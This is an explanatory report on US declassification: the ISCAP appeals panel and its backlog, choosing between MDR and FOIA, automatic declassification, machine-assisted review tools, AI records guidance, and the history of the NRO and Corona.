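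The State, Defense and Justice departments each send one senior official to ISCAP, as do the National Security Advisor, the National Archives and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The CIA may add a seventh voting member when the panel discusses information that the agency originated. The president picks the chair from among the regular members. ISOO's director serves as executive secretary and runs the support staff, but has no vote.

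Staff collect the documents and prepare briefing books. Lower-level representatives of the members then discuss each case, consult specialists and compare the document with what the government has already released. ISOO's *32 CFR Part 2003-ISCAP Bylaws* (2012) requires at least five members for a meeting and gives each member one vote. A majority of the members present must vote to overturn an agency's decision, so abstaining has the same effect as voting for secrecy. If all six attend and two abstain, for example, the other four must all vote for release.

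The panel can uphold the agency's decision, reverse it wholly or partly, or send the case back to the agency. If it orders a release, the agency head has 60 days to ask the president, through the National Security Advisor, to overrule it. The document stays classified in the meantime. A requester who loses has no such appeal, according to *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) & Classified Records at a Glance*, a guide from OGIS, the federal office that helps resolve FOIA disputes.

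Only the president can overturn the panel's decisions because, in legal terms, its members are helping the president use presidential power over secrets. Section 5.3 of the classification order, which ISOO publishes, makes this the panel's sole purpose and leaves decisions to its discretion "unless changed by the President". A department head must therefore accept the result or persuade the president to reverse it. This also makes the panel vulnerable, since a president could abolish it or change its rules with a new order.

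The appeals panel decides by majority vote, so an agency cannot win on its own vote, and the other members are often less attached to its secret. This can offset any tendency among members to protect one another, though all of them work for the executive branch and several come from agencies with many secrets of their own. In 1998 the panel ordered the full release of a 1964 White House memo on the emergency use of nuclear weapons, after defense agencies had withheld its substance. The Federation of American Scientists noted that in each of a group of later cases, the panel had overruled one of its own member agencies, and took this as evidence for letting people outside the originating agency decide.

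### The panel's record

According to Unredacted, the panel reviewed more than 2,400 documents from 1996 through fiscal year 2015 and released additional material from over 1,800 of them, including 694 released in full. Later figures come from the National Archives' presentation *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) and the Information Security Oversight Office's report for 2024.

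| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency's decision upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to fiscal year 2019 | 3,168 | 998 (32%) | 1,367 (43%) | 803 (25%) |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 55 (38%) | 57 (39%) | 33 (23%) |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |

Through 2019, requesters obtained additional text from three quarters of the documents. They won at least part of their case in 3.7% of the court rulings that Mart and Ginsburg counted. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one counts documents and the other rulings, and an agency may release records voluntarily before a judge rules. A partial declassification may also release very little text. But the gap is probably too wide for these differences to explain all of it. Panel members have clearances, read the disputed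 document and know what other agencies have released, so they have much less reason than a judge to take the originating agency's word.

Outcomes also depend heavily on what people request. Between 2015 and 2019 the panel released at least part of 70 of the 73 documents it reviewed for Michael Ravnitzky, but only 66 of 95 for William Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive. These results are weak evidence of the odds for a recent document on an active program, because the known cases are mostly historical. For example, one appeal the panel decided in fiscal year 2024 concerned documents on US involvement in Laos in 1961. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library had withheld them in full, and the panel released all of them.

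The panel decided the Laos appeal, which had a case number from 2014, in the same year as an appeal with a 2015 number for 18 military intelligence documents on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. The panel had 221 appeals waiting at the end of fiscal year 2010 and 1,286 at the end of fiscal year 2019. Over the same period, the number it decided each year fell from 49 to 24, and in 2024 it decided only 14. That year it also received 34 new appeals and closed another 44 because they did not meet the rules or the requesters had withdrawn them. At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need about 86 years to decide the roughly 1,200 pending appeals, even if nobody filed another. Closing appeals on procedural grounds shortens that time, but those requesters do not get a ruling on their documents.

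Money and priorities are both part of the trouble. In 2019 the panel's staff listed a small workforce, budget limits and a government shutdown among their problems. When a volume of the State Department's official history of US foreign relations, covering national security policy from 1977 to 1980, was delayed, the National Security Advisor asked the panel to step in. The panel declassified 60 documents in full or in part for that volume, compared with 47 for everyone who had filed appeals in fiscal year 2019.

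### Who files the appeals

LLRX's 2024 analysis of the panel's public log counted 1,195 pending appeals and found that three people had filed 820 of them, or 69%. Allan Johnson, a retired Air Force officer and historian, had 424, Burr had 269, and Peter Pesavento, another historian, had 127. Most of the rest came from academics, authors and researchers. According to LLRX, the process is too slow and obscure for most journalists to use. The Air Force had the most pending appeals, with 227, followed by the Office of the Secretary of Defense with 172 and the CIA with 148. These agency counts are rough, because LLRX's breakdowns by agency and by year add up to different totals.

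The three historians are hard to blame for the queue, since a researcher who expects each answer to take ten years has good reason to file early and often. Their appeals also benefit other people, because the panel posts online what it declassifies. When staff asked requesters in 2019 whether they still wanted their appeals decided, nobody wanted to withdraw. Still, a few people with similar interests do narrow the range of questions that reach the panel, and LLRX raised the possibility of limiting how many appeals one person can file. In Unredacted, an appellant who admitted adding to the backlog advised others to set priorities and not to appeal over a missing sentence or two.

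The agencies cause much of the delay. LLRX found about 400 appeals in which the panel was still waiting for agencies to send the documents, including 290 appeals from before 2018. Agencies had also largely failed to apply the panel's rulings to similar records. The panel's chair, Roslyn Mazer, hoped in 1999 that its decisions would affect many thousands of documents beyond those it reviewed. But the classification order required agencies only to "consider" the rulings, and the panel published no real explanation of its reasons, so an agency could lose one case and still withhold the same kind of information from the next requester.

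### The August 2026 reforms

On August 17, 2026, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, signed Notice 2026-05, which changes how the panel handles appeals. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reported that the panel had over 1,200 appeals on its docket, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. In those cases, the panel would often review a document before the agency had made any decision about it.

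The panel can now check its docket for such cases and vote to remand them, or send them back to the agency. The notice (ISOO, 2026) gives agencies another year to decide a request they ignored and another 180 days to decide an internal appeal they ignored, plus 30 days in each case for the panel's staff to notify the agency. A remanded case stays on the panel's docket with a new status. The notice sets no penalty for missing the new deadline and no limit on the number of remands.

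Thomas also gave the panel's decisions more force as precedents. Agencies must revise their classification and declassification guides to match a ruling, apply it in their own reviews, and tell the panel about other pending cases the ruling might affect. Requesters may also point out such cases. ISOO's staff will ask agencies to confirm the changes, and its inspectors will check the guides. Two years earlier, LLRX had recommended binding precedents and penalties for agencies that were slow to send records. The notice does not create those penalties.

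### How long an answer takes

Return to the historian's Air Force memo, and assume that the Air Force never replies, the panel remands the case, and the Air Force still does not reply. The shortest possible route to a release looks like this:

1. The Air Force lets the first year pass (365 days).
2. The historian appeals at once, the panel votes the same day to remand, and its staff use their full 30 days to notify the Air Force (30 days).
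3. The Air Force lets the second year pass (365 days).
4. The panel votes that day to release the memo, and the Air Force's 60 days for having the president overrule it run out (60 days).

The total is 820 days, or about two years and three months. A refusal would be final after 760 days, because the historian cannot appeal to the president. This assumes that the Air Force ignored the historian but promptly sent the panel the memo. If the Air Force instead denied the request late in the second year, the historian might also have to go through the internal appeal, which could add another 180 days before the panel ruled.

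The historian would realistically wait about 11 years, with one year without a response and then roughly ten on the panel's docket, including the remand. That is how long the Laos appeal took, and LLRX found that waits of more than a decade were routine. If the case went to the back of the line after the remand, the total would be closer to 12. A case that raises a new or important question could move faster, since the panel does not work strictly in order. After the August reforms, ISOO announced a ruling on records about the September 11 attacks in two appeals with numbers from 2022 and 2023. At that pace, the historian would have an answer in four or five years.

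### Will remands clear the queue?

There is a sensible case for remanding appeals to agencies that ignored the original requests. The agencies' reviewers know the subject, and the panel's six senior officials, who meet about once a month, should not have to do the initial review. If the agencies decided these requests and released enough to satisfy the requesters, the panel's docket could shrink by more than 600 appeals. Someone who has already waited eight years would lose little by waiting one more year with a deadline, because the panel was unlikely to reach the case sooner.

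But the remand gives agencies no more staff, and they already had a duty to keep working on requests after an appeal. An office that could not answer within the first year may not be able to answer within the second, especially if dozens of old cases come back at once. Requesters who went to the panel promptly after one year would then have waited another year without an answer. Denials would also return to the panel, though with an explanation that should make them easier to decide. Even if no remanded case returned, about 600 cases would remain, which would take more than 40 years to decide at the 2024 rate.

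Remands will probably shorten the docket somewhat without making the panel quick. The rules on precedent could help more, because one ruling on a type of intelligence report could settle many appeals from the same few historians. LLRX doubted that decisions about individual documents would always apply to others, and agencies can usually find some difference between two records. Readers could check the panel's log of appeals, which the staff used to update every quarter, to see whether agencies answer remanded cases within the extra year.

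### When to choose MDR and when to choose FOIA

When a requester seeks the same record under both FOIA and mandatory declassification review (MDR), the agency must ask the requester to choose one. If the requester does not choose, the agency treats the request as a FOIA request, unless only MDR covers the record.

| | FOIA | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| What the request can cover | Classified or unclassified records, including everything on a topic | A specific classified document or a very narrow set |
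| Agency's deadline | 20 working days, plus ten in unusual circumstances | One year |
| Time to file an internal appeal | 90 days | 60 days |
| Who decides in the end | A federal judge, subject to appeal | ISCAP, unless the president overrules it |
| Cost | Possible fees, and usually a lawyer if the case goes to court | Possible fees, but no need for a lawyer |

Fees rarely determine whether a requester chooses FOIA or MDR, since agencies may charge for either. The Treasury's MDR rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allow charges for searching, reviewing and copying. Requesters save more by avoiding a lawsuit.

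MDR used to have the advantage of speed. Unredacted's *FOIA Tip No. 8* (2010) described it as often quicker, simpler and easier to win than FOIA, and *Another Way* suggested it for agencies with long FOIA backlogs because a requester could go to the panel after a year. That was good advice when the panel had a couple of hundred cases. Now that it has more than 1,200, a requester who expects the agency to stall is generally better off using FOIA and being prepared to sue.

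A judge can pressure an agency in ways the appeals panel cannot. In January 2026, in a FOIA case against the Defense Intelligence Agency, a federal judge instructed the agency's top lawyer to attend a hearing if the agency failed to process its documents on time. Even so, the agency told the court in June that it had finished, which was false, and in August it still could not say when other agencies would return the remaining records.

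MDR remains the better choice for a historian who can name an old document, does not need it soon and cannot afford a lawsuit. It also suits cases where the only real dispute is whether the document should still be classified, since the panel will examine that question much more closely than most judges. A journalist investigating a current program is better served by FOIA, because a request can cover a whole subject and also reach unclassified records. A requester who starts with MDR can still turn to FOIA later. Moving from FOIA to MDR can take longer, because the panel will not hear an appeal while the information is before a court or for two years after a court has reviewed it.

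## Automatic declassification, its exemptions and the backlog of digital records

Under the 2009 classification order, a classified record of permanent historical value automatically loses its classification on December 31 of the 25th year after its creation, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. For the Air Force memo of March 3, 1986, that date would have been December 31, 2011, so in principle the historian looking for it should not have needed to request it. But agencies review old records before the deadline to find information they may keep secret, and they have far more records than their reviewers can read.

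### The 25-, 50- and 75-year rules

Bill Clinton's 1995 order created automatic declassification. David (2007), in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, called it the first process for quickly opening huge numbers of records dating back to World War II, but judged its success mixed. The early deadlines slipped, and in 2003 George W. Bush's order postponed the deadline for pre-1982 records to the end of 2006, according to David (2013).

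The rule covers only records that the government has decided to keep permanently. Any other classified record can stay secret until the agency destroys it. For a block of related files, the waiting period starts from the date of the newest record. If the 1986 memo is in a block that runs to 1995, its declassification date moves from 2011 to 2020.

To keep information secret for longer, an agency must expect its release to "clearly and demonstrably" cause one of nine harms, a stricter test than the one for classifying it in the first place. Six of the nine categories in the order, which ISOO publishes, bear on weapons, codes and intelligence. They cover information that would:

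- reveal a human source, or impair an intelligence method that is in use, available or under development
- help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction
- impair US cryptologic systems or activities
- impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon system
- reveal war plans still in effect, or parts of old plans that current ones reuse
- reveal current vulnerabilities of systems, installations or infrastructure, or seriously impair emergency plans

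The other three categories concern foreign relations, the protection of the president and other officials, and statutes or treaties that forbid release. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives each category a code, so "25X1" on an old document means the agency is protecting a source or method.

Most of these categories concern present harm. For example, a 1986 radar that every major military has since surpassed should not qualify as state-of-the-art. The categories for codes and weapons of mass destruction have no such limit.

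An agency must ask for an exemption at least a year before the deadline, describe the information in detail and propose a new date or event for its release. ISCAP, the interagency appeals panel, decides whether to grant the exemption. According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, records lose their classification if the panel does not approve. An agency may also seek a delay for a whole series of files if the information in it "almost invariably" falls within the nine categories.

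| Age of the record | What an agency may still keep secret |
|---|---|
| 25 years | Information in the nine categories, with the panel's approval |
| 50 years | The identity of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction; other information in extraordinary cases |
| 75 years | Specific information that the agency head proposes to exempt and the panel formally approves |

The 2009 order sets no final declassification date for information that the panel exempts at 75 years, and it does not cover Restricted Data, the nuclear secrets that Congress protects by statute. Its text is therefore weaker than the description in the White House's *21st Century Government*, which presented the order as the first to establish that no record may stay classified indefinitely. The order also lets agencies take up to five extra years for storage media that make review harder or more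 expensive, and up to three for records they overlooked.

### Why people still read the pages

An agency that doesn't claim an exemption before the automatic declassification date loses the right to keep the information secret, so cautious agencies review everything first. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that this review took the equivalent of 390 full-time employees across the government in fiscal year 2024, and that another 45 reviewed records that had already received exemptions. Agencies reported using 649 people to inspect their own classification programs, more than both review groups combined.

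A record often contains several agencies' secrets. Suppose the 1986 memo includes a paragraph from a CIA report on Soviet aircraft. The Air Force can declassify its own information but not the CIA's, so its reviewer marks the memo for referral. The National Declassification Center, part of the National Archives, later sends it to the CIA. If the CIA gives no final answer within a year, its information in the memo automatically loses its classification.

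That is an unusually tough penalty for delay, but the year begins only when the center makes the referral. The order lets the center schedule referrals by priority, so a low-priority record can wait a long time before the CIA's year begins. When an agency's own review facility makes the referral, the other agency has three years.

Nuclear information gets a separate check. Congress passed the Kyl-Lott amendments in 1998 and 1999 out of concern that agencies were accidentally releasing nuclear secrets under Clinton's order. Reviewers must go through a set of records page by page unless it is highly unlikely to contain such secrets. The check covers both Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, which despite its name is still classified and includes such things as the number and location of warheads. The 1999 amendment extended the check to records that agencies had already declassified.

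The National Security Archive reported that by 2006 the Energy Department had spent over $22 million surveying more than 200 million released pages and had withdrawn 6,640 of them. That is about one page in 30,000, at roughly $3,300 for each page withdrawn. The law requires the search without distinguishing between a usable bomb design, which might justify the whole expense, and the location of a warhead that left Europe decades ago, which would not.

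The National Archives cannot shorten this process. It holds the old records, but it may declassify them only under the guides of the agencies that created them and its agreements with those agencies. Each agency keeps the power to exempt its own information. Agencies can lend staff to the National Declassification Center with authority to make these decisions there, which helps, but those staff still answer to the agency whose secrets they are reviewing.

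### The backlog on paper and on servers

When President Obama established the center in December 2009, he gave it four years to clear a backlog of more than 400 million pages. After a recount, the center put the total at about 350 million pages, and in early 2014 it announced that it had finished assessing them. Some had to stay secret, and others still needed more review or processing before researchers could read them.

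The Defense Department still has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages, according to a notice to industry cited in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If all of them needed declassification review, each of the government's 390 automatic declassification staff would have about 359,000 pages to read. At a page a minute, eight hours a day, this would take them a little over three years, assuming they did nothing else and no referrals came back.

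Digital records pose a much larger problem. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, warned in 2012 that one intelligence agency was producing about a petabyte of classified data every 18 months. It estimated that reviewing this by hand would take two million employees a year. The estimate is old and deliberately dramatic, since much of the data is likely to be imagery, raw data and duplicates that nobody would read line by line. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, that agency alone would need 20,000 reviewers.

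No official figure shows how large the digital backlog is now. ISOO stopped publishing government-wide counts of pages reviewed after its report for 2017. The board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) calls for a modern, centralised system for classified records and for more resources, but does not measure the backlog. Without a count, Congress cannot tell whether a new tool or a bigger budget is reducing it.

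### The 9/11 Commission's records

Two small sets of papers show how hard it is to release records even when senior officials want them released. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, wanted the government to open the commission's records as fully as possible. Congress placed the commission in the legislative branch, so FOIA does not cover its files.

The board has concentrated on a summary of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence report prepared for the president each morning, and on records of 17 interviews. The 7,000-word summary covers three years of reporting on al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan before the attacks. The board chose it because opening the daily briefs themselves would have required several agencies to review a large volume of very sensitive material.

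The board wrote to the president about the records in 2021. In November 2022 the government released the record of the commission's interview with President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney, under an ISCAP case number from 2012. But the notes of interviews with five other people were still secret in September 2026, according to the board's *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026). The five include George Tenet, who led the CIA at the time of the attacks, and the national security advisors Condoleezza Rice and Sandy Berger.

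A government shutdown delayed the board's public meeting at the Capitol from October 2025 to January 2026. On June 30 the board wrote to President Trump, and by September the records were before ISCAP. They were not released by the anniversary. The board was still discussing next steps on September 16, according to its *PIDB Executive Session held on September 16, 2026* (2026).

The 25-year rule will not force the release of these papers in 2026, although the board has presented the 25-year mark as an approaching deadline. Intelligence reports from 2001 reach the mark on December 31, 2026. The commission did most of its work in 2003 and 2004, so its own summary and interview notes reach the mark at the end of 2028 or 2029. Even then, agencies can claim exemptions for sources and methods.

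Some caution is reasonable, because a summary of what the CIA knew about al-Qaeda could reveal how the agency learned it. But a reviewer could read 7,000 words in under an hour and mark the sensitive lines within a few days, so the amount of reading cannot explain a five-year delay. The agencies whose information is in the summary have to agree to release it, and the board can only recommend that they do.

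### Machine-assisted review

Software could help reviewers read the records and make consistent decisions. In a typical system, engineers train a model on documents that people have already reviewed. The model scores new documents by how likely they are to contain something secret. Documents with low scores can go straight to release or to a quick check, and people read the rest. The software can also find copies of the same email in many inboxes, so that reviewers need to decide on it only once.

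In the early 2010s, researchers at the University of Texas tested software on Reagan White House emails for the CIA and the National Archives. In 2018, the Pentagon was looking for a tool to suggest classification levels and redact documents automatically, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018).

In May 2025, the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a university research center, briefed the board on its tests of machine learning models on real government data. ARLIS wanted to find out which models could help with declassification, and eventually with FOIA requests and the review of former officials' manuscripts. In July, the CIA showed the board several tools that speed up parts of its release process. The board's report gives no error rates for any of them.

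The State Department has disclosed more. In a pilot that began in 2022, it trained a model on reviewers' declassification decisions about diplomatic cables from 1995 and 1996, then had it propose decisions for cables from 1997. The department said that the model agreed with human reviewers at least 97% of the time. This is encouraging, but agreement is a poor measure when most documents are safe to release. If the reviewers had released 97 of every 100 cables, a program that released everything would also have agreed with them 97% of the time. Agreement is also a poor measure if the reviewers were wrong, and their excessive caution is part of the problem.

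The two kinds of error need separate figures. The invented numbers below show what happens when an agency makes the same tool stricter in a review of one million documents, 20,000 of which contain something that should stay secret.

| Setting | Secrets released by mistake | Harmless documents held back for review | Total left for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99% of secrets, flags 10% of harmless documents | 200 | 98,000 | 117,800 |
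| Catches 99.9% of secrets, flags 40% of harmless documents | 20 | 392,000 | 411,980 |

An official who signs off on releases will prefer the stricter setting, because delaying another 294,000 documents will not cause the outcry that exposing one informant would. If nobody then hires people to read the flagged documents, the tool will mainly have put the backlog in better order. Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, reported in September that AI might lead agencies to withhold even more when answering FOIA requests.

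The most ambitious project is the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). According to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the system would manage classification from beginning to end, including guidance on declassification, mainly so that the military can share data faster. The Air Force asked companies for ideas on August 28, 2026, and gave them one week to reply.

On October 5 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale deployment of ACME within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions, which only designated officials may now make. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models it would use. The Air Force and ARLIS have since briefed the board, whose members discussed in November what they had learned, according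 to the board's notice, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (2026). The notice mentions no results.

ACME could make later declassification much easier if it attached a specific reason and a date to each record when it was created. It could also spread mistakes faster, because software that relies on a vague entry in a classification guide will apply it to every document it processes. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that AI could reduce misclassification but might also produce it faster. He added that an adversary might piece together a secret from separately declassified facts, a risk that grows with the speed of release.

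It would be sensible to use software first on old records that rarely contain information that is still sensitive, such as logistics files and routine cables, and have people review files on informants and weapon designs. Specialists could check a random sample of both the released and the withheld documents, and agencies could publish the error rate for each. Records can still be released wrongly, as they have been under existing methods. But requiring software to make no such errors would in practice keep most digital records secret indefinitely, because no one will ever get around to reading them.

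### Records that agencies never keep

A record can be declassified only if it still exists. On August 21, 2026, the National Archives told agencies in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* when their use of AI creates records that they must keep. Whether AI material is a record depends, for example, on whether staff relied on it for a decision, used it in official business, circulated it or saved it in an agency system. Using an AI system does not by itself create a record.

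| Probably a federal record | Probably not a federal record |
|---|---|
| Prompts saved in an agency system and shared or used officially | Answers that the agency never uses |
| AI meeting summaries that staff circulate | Meeting notes kept only to jog one person's memory |
| Activity logs that an agency captures for an investigation | Activity logs kept only for an employee's convenience |
| Models or code written by or for the agency | Commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, unless significantly modified |

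Agencies that need a record for less than 180 days may destroy it after that need ends, unless it has financial or legal importance. They may also destroy an intermediary record as soon as they have created the later record that it fed into.

An analyst might ask a model to summarise ten intelligence reports, use the summary to draft a memo and send the memo to a senior official. The memo is a record, but the summary may count as an intermediary record, which the agency can delete when the memo is finished. If it does, a historian who obtains the memo 25 years later could not see that the model had left out a warning in the seventh report, or what the analyst had asked the model to look for.

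The Archives has a fair reason not to require agencies to keep every exchange with AI. Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that the government had more than 3.4 million AI users in May 2026, and saving every passing question would add enormously to the digital backlog. People have also always thrown away rough notes, but AI, unlike rough notes, can write the first draft of a document. The guidance lets each agency decide what counts as a record, and agencies have little reason to keep material that might later embarrass them.

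The guidance also places records of testing and evaluating an agency's AI tools under general schedules, which allow the agency to destroy them after a set period. If that period is shorter than 25 years, the agency can destroy the records before automatic declassification applies. Tests that an agency performs as part of its mission, such as assessing other organisations' models, may fall under different schedules. It would be safer to permanently keep the prompts, outputs and test results behind any major decision, and allow the rest to be destroyed.

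### Would more money or a stronger Archives help?

One proposal would require agencies to spend at least 10% as much on declassifying records as they spend on classification. Classification cost $18.39 billion in 2017, so the minimum at that level would be about $1.84 billion a year. Declassification cost roughly $100 million a year in the mid-2010s. At an assumed $150,000 per employee, $1.84 billion could pay for about 12,000 people, compared with 1,384 in 2024.

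That would be plenty for the paper backlog but not enough to read digital records one by one, so most of the money would have to go to software, common formats and storage. The rule would also attach a financial cost to secrecy, which agencies now treat as nearly free.

The weak point is that the 10% depends on agencies' cost reports, which are erratic. Ten percent of the reported cost of security clearance investigations, for instance, would have been $150 million in 2021 and $30 million in 2023. Agencies would also gain by reporting lower costs. Congress could avoid both problems by setting a fixed amount and requiring agencies to report how many pages they reviewed and released.

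The other proposal would let the National Archives release old records without the originating agency's consent. The strongest evidence for it is ISCAP's record of releasing text that agencies had withheld. One decision by the Archives could also replace a series of referrals.

Agencies would answer that archivists may not recognise information that is still sensitive. An innocent-looking name in a cable from the 1990s could belong to an informant who is still alive, or whose family is. This objection is convincing for intelligence files, but much less so for a logistics report. As a compromise, the president could order the Archives, without going through Congress, to release records at 25 years unless an agency, within a fixed time, identified a specific passage and explained the harm. ISCAP would settle disputes. For that to work, the time limit would have to run from the record's 25th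 anniversary, whether or not anyone had sent out a referral. The check for nuclear information would remain, because only Congress can change the Kyl-Lott amendments.

The 9/11 summary has been held up by the need for agencies' consent, not by a shortage of reviewers, so giving the Archives more power would help more than extra funding. Funding would help more with the emails that will start reaching the 25-year mark in large numbers over the next decade.

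## Secret programs revealed by executive decision: the National Reconnaissance Office and Corona

A president can order the release of old secrets without waiting for someone to request the right document. In the 1990s, two administrations chose to disclose secrets about America's spy satellites. In 1992 the Defense Department admitted that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) existed, after it had been building and running the satellites in secret for 31 years. In 1995 President Bill Clinton ordered the release of the photographs from Corona, the first satellite program to take pictures of the Soviet Union from space.

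### Classifying the fact that a program exists

The government usually admits that a classified program exists and keeps the details secret. For a few programs, it also classifies their existence, which officials call the "fact of" the program. According to a 1963 memo in *Out of the Black* (Richelson, 2008), a collection of declassified documents, the NRO's name was Secret and the existence of the wider program it managed was Top Secret.

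Keeping a program's existence secret obstructs every kind of request. An outsider who doesn't know the program's name can hardly describe its records, and one who guesses the name will get a Glomar response, even if newspapers have already printed it. Reviewers also have to black out the name in other agencies' records, so a historian reading a released Air Force memo can't tell what is missing. Planning for the 1992 announcement of the NRO's existence included finding staff to answer FOIA requests.

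### Corona's cover story

President Dwight Eisenhower approved Corona in 1958 as a joint project of the CIA and the Air Force. The satellite photographed the ground and dropped the film in a capsule, which a plane was supposed to catch as it parachuted over the Pacific. Nobody could hide the rocket launches in California, so the Air Force announced them as Discoverer, a scientific program. Essays published by the National Reconnaissance Office describe the work that went into this cover, including a life-support system for primates.

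The cover story persisted after it was no longer needed. In a declassified memo from 1973 or later, a National Reconnaissance Office official corrected a claim that a capsule had carried data on propulsion and communications. The official thought the mistake probably came from the old Discoverer publicity.

The first eight missions with cameras, starting in June 1959, produced no pictures. On one, an engine burned too long, on another, the satellite tumbled, and on a third, the parachute tore. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane, which ended flights over its territory and left the United States without a way to photograph it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*, engineers then changed the small rockets that spun the capsule, in case the old ones were making it cartwheel. Discoverer XIII returned its capsule that August, carrying an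 American flag and no film. Eisenhower displayed the flag at the White House.

A week later Discoverer XIV brought back the first film. That mission covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. The supposed Soviet lead in missiles, known as the "missile gap," was a major issue in the 1960 presidential election, but voters had heard nothing about the satellites. Reconnaissance photographs eventually showed that the gap did not exist.

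### An office that outsiders already knew about

Satellite reconnaissance was not completely secret at first. Eisenhower wanted Samos, a separate Air Force satellite project, to be public except for its operations, its pictures and work on sharper cameras. The Pentagon's telephone directory for April 1961 listed the office in charge of it. That September the Pentagon and the CIA put their satellite programs under the new NRO, and the whole subject became secret. The Kennedy administration feared that Soviet leaders would feel compelled to attack satellites the United States openly acknowledged, as they had attacked the U-2.

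Congress knew very little about the National Reconnaissance Office. Melvin Laird, a congressman who later became defense secretary, recalled that at first only five members of the House Appropriations Committee knew about it. *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001), an official history, found that the subcommittees overseeing intelligence typically met about five times a year in the 1960s, for a few hours each time. Some members preferred to know little, including Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who said there were subjects he would rather not know about.

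The name came out gradually all the same:

| Date | What outsiders learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | The office's name | A passing mention in The New York Times |
| December 1973 | That a secret office ran the spy satellites | A Washington Post article, after a congressional report let the name slip |
| October 1978 | That the United States took photographs from satellites | A speech by President Jimmy Carter |
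| March 1981 | That the Reagan administration was reportedly considering an official admission | The New York Times |

After the Post's article, the Pentagon's press office confirmed the NRO's existence to reporters who asked, but the government did not count this as declassification. In 1980 a consultant, Abraham Wagner, mentioned the practice in a paper meant to start a discussion at the NRO about whether to end the secrecy. The NRO's deputy director apparently circled the sentence, and the press office stopped confirming that the agency existed, seemingly as a result.

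By then the secrecy protected very little. In 1978 a former CIA employee, William Kampiles, had sold the Soviet Union the manual for the newest American spy satellite. In 1979 the staff of Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, concluded that the office's name failed "to meet the test of classification". Turner planned to release it, but Carter left office first. When Turner wrote about the NRO in a magazine in 1991, he still had to call it the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency".

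### The admission of September 1992

In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, CIA director Robert Gates asked a panel to review the NRO. Its chairman, Robert Fuhrman, was a former chief operating officer of Lockheed, which had built much of Corona. The panel recommended admitting that the office existed. The Senate Intelligence Committee and the NRO's director, Martin Faga, agreed, but the office's own security staff preferred to keep it secret. Far more people in government were also using the satellites' pictures by then, which made the secrecy inconvenient.

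Officials took five months to prepare a one-page announcement. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992) gave the NRO's mission, chain of command, three top officials and address, and stated that no other information about it had been declassified. Officials had considered describing how the office was organised and admitting it ran satellites that intercept signals, but decided against both. They told employees to keep their jobs there secret for the time being and advised them which entrances to use to avoid the press.

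The Pentagon also drafted a bill to let the NRO withhold information about its organisation and functions from FOIA requesters. Nobody introduced it, but the office later obtained the exemption for operational files that the CIA had. Requesters could now name the NRO when asking for its records, but could still get few records about its real work.

### A headquarters and $3.7 billion

The announcement left the NRO's budget and a large building project secret. In 1990 the office had bought 68 acres in Chantilly, Virginia, to bring its scattered staff together. Because the NRO did not officially exist, a subsidiary of the aerospace company Rockwell International signed the deal. As Moreno (2015) explains in *Westfields*, an article in the NRO's own journal, Rockwell charged no fee for the cover, but the arrangement added costs such as local property taxes that an openly federal building might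 have avoided.

The cover for the NRO's new office complex lasted almost two years after the agency's existence became public. Clinton declassified the project in August 1994, when the four towers were nearly complete, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Huge Spy Office Sneaks Up on Senators* (1994). Two days later, the Senate Intelligence Committee held the first public hearing in the NRO's history.

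The committee's vice chairman, John Warner, conceded that the senators had known about the building. They had approved the purchase of the land, and Faga had sent the congressional committees 22 letters about the project. But the NRO had spread the cost through its "base" budget for routine operations, where no line showed the total. In 1992 it told Senate staff that construction would cost $175 per square foot, which implied about $186 million. An NRO chart given to the committee's auditors in 1994 showed $347 million. The figure became $310 million when Clinton declassified the project, according to the committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995).

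Some of that gap arose because the price per square foot excluded taxes and furniture. But people outside the Senate were confused too. James Woolsey, by then CIA director and responsible for approving the NRO's budget, testified that he had learned the total only "very recently". Senator Howard Metzenbaum said that the NRO itself had struggled to work out the figure. He also complained that committee members had once been forbidden to say the office's name or initials in public, even though newspapers printed them.

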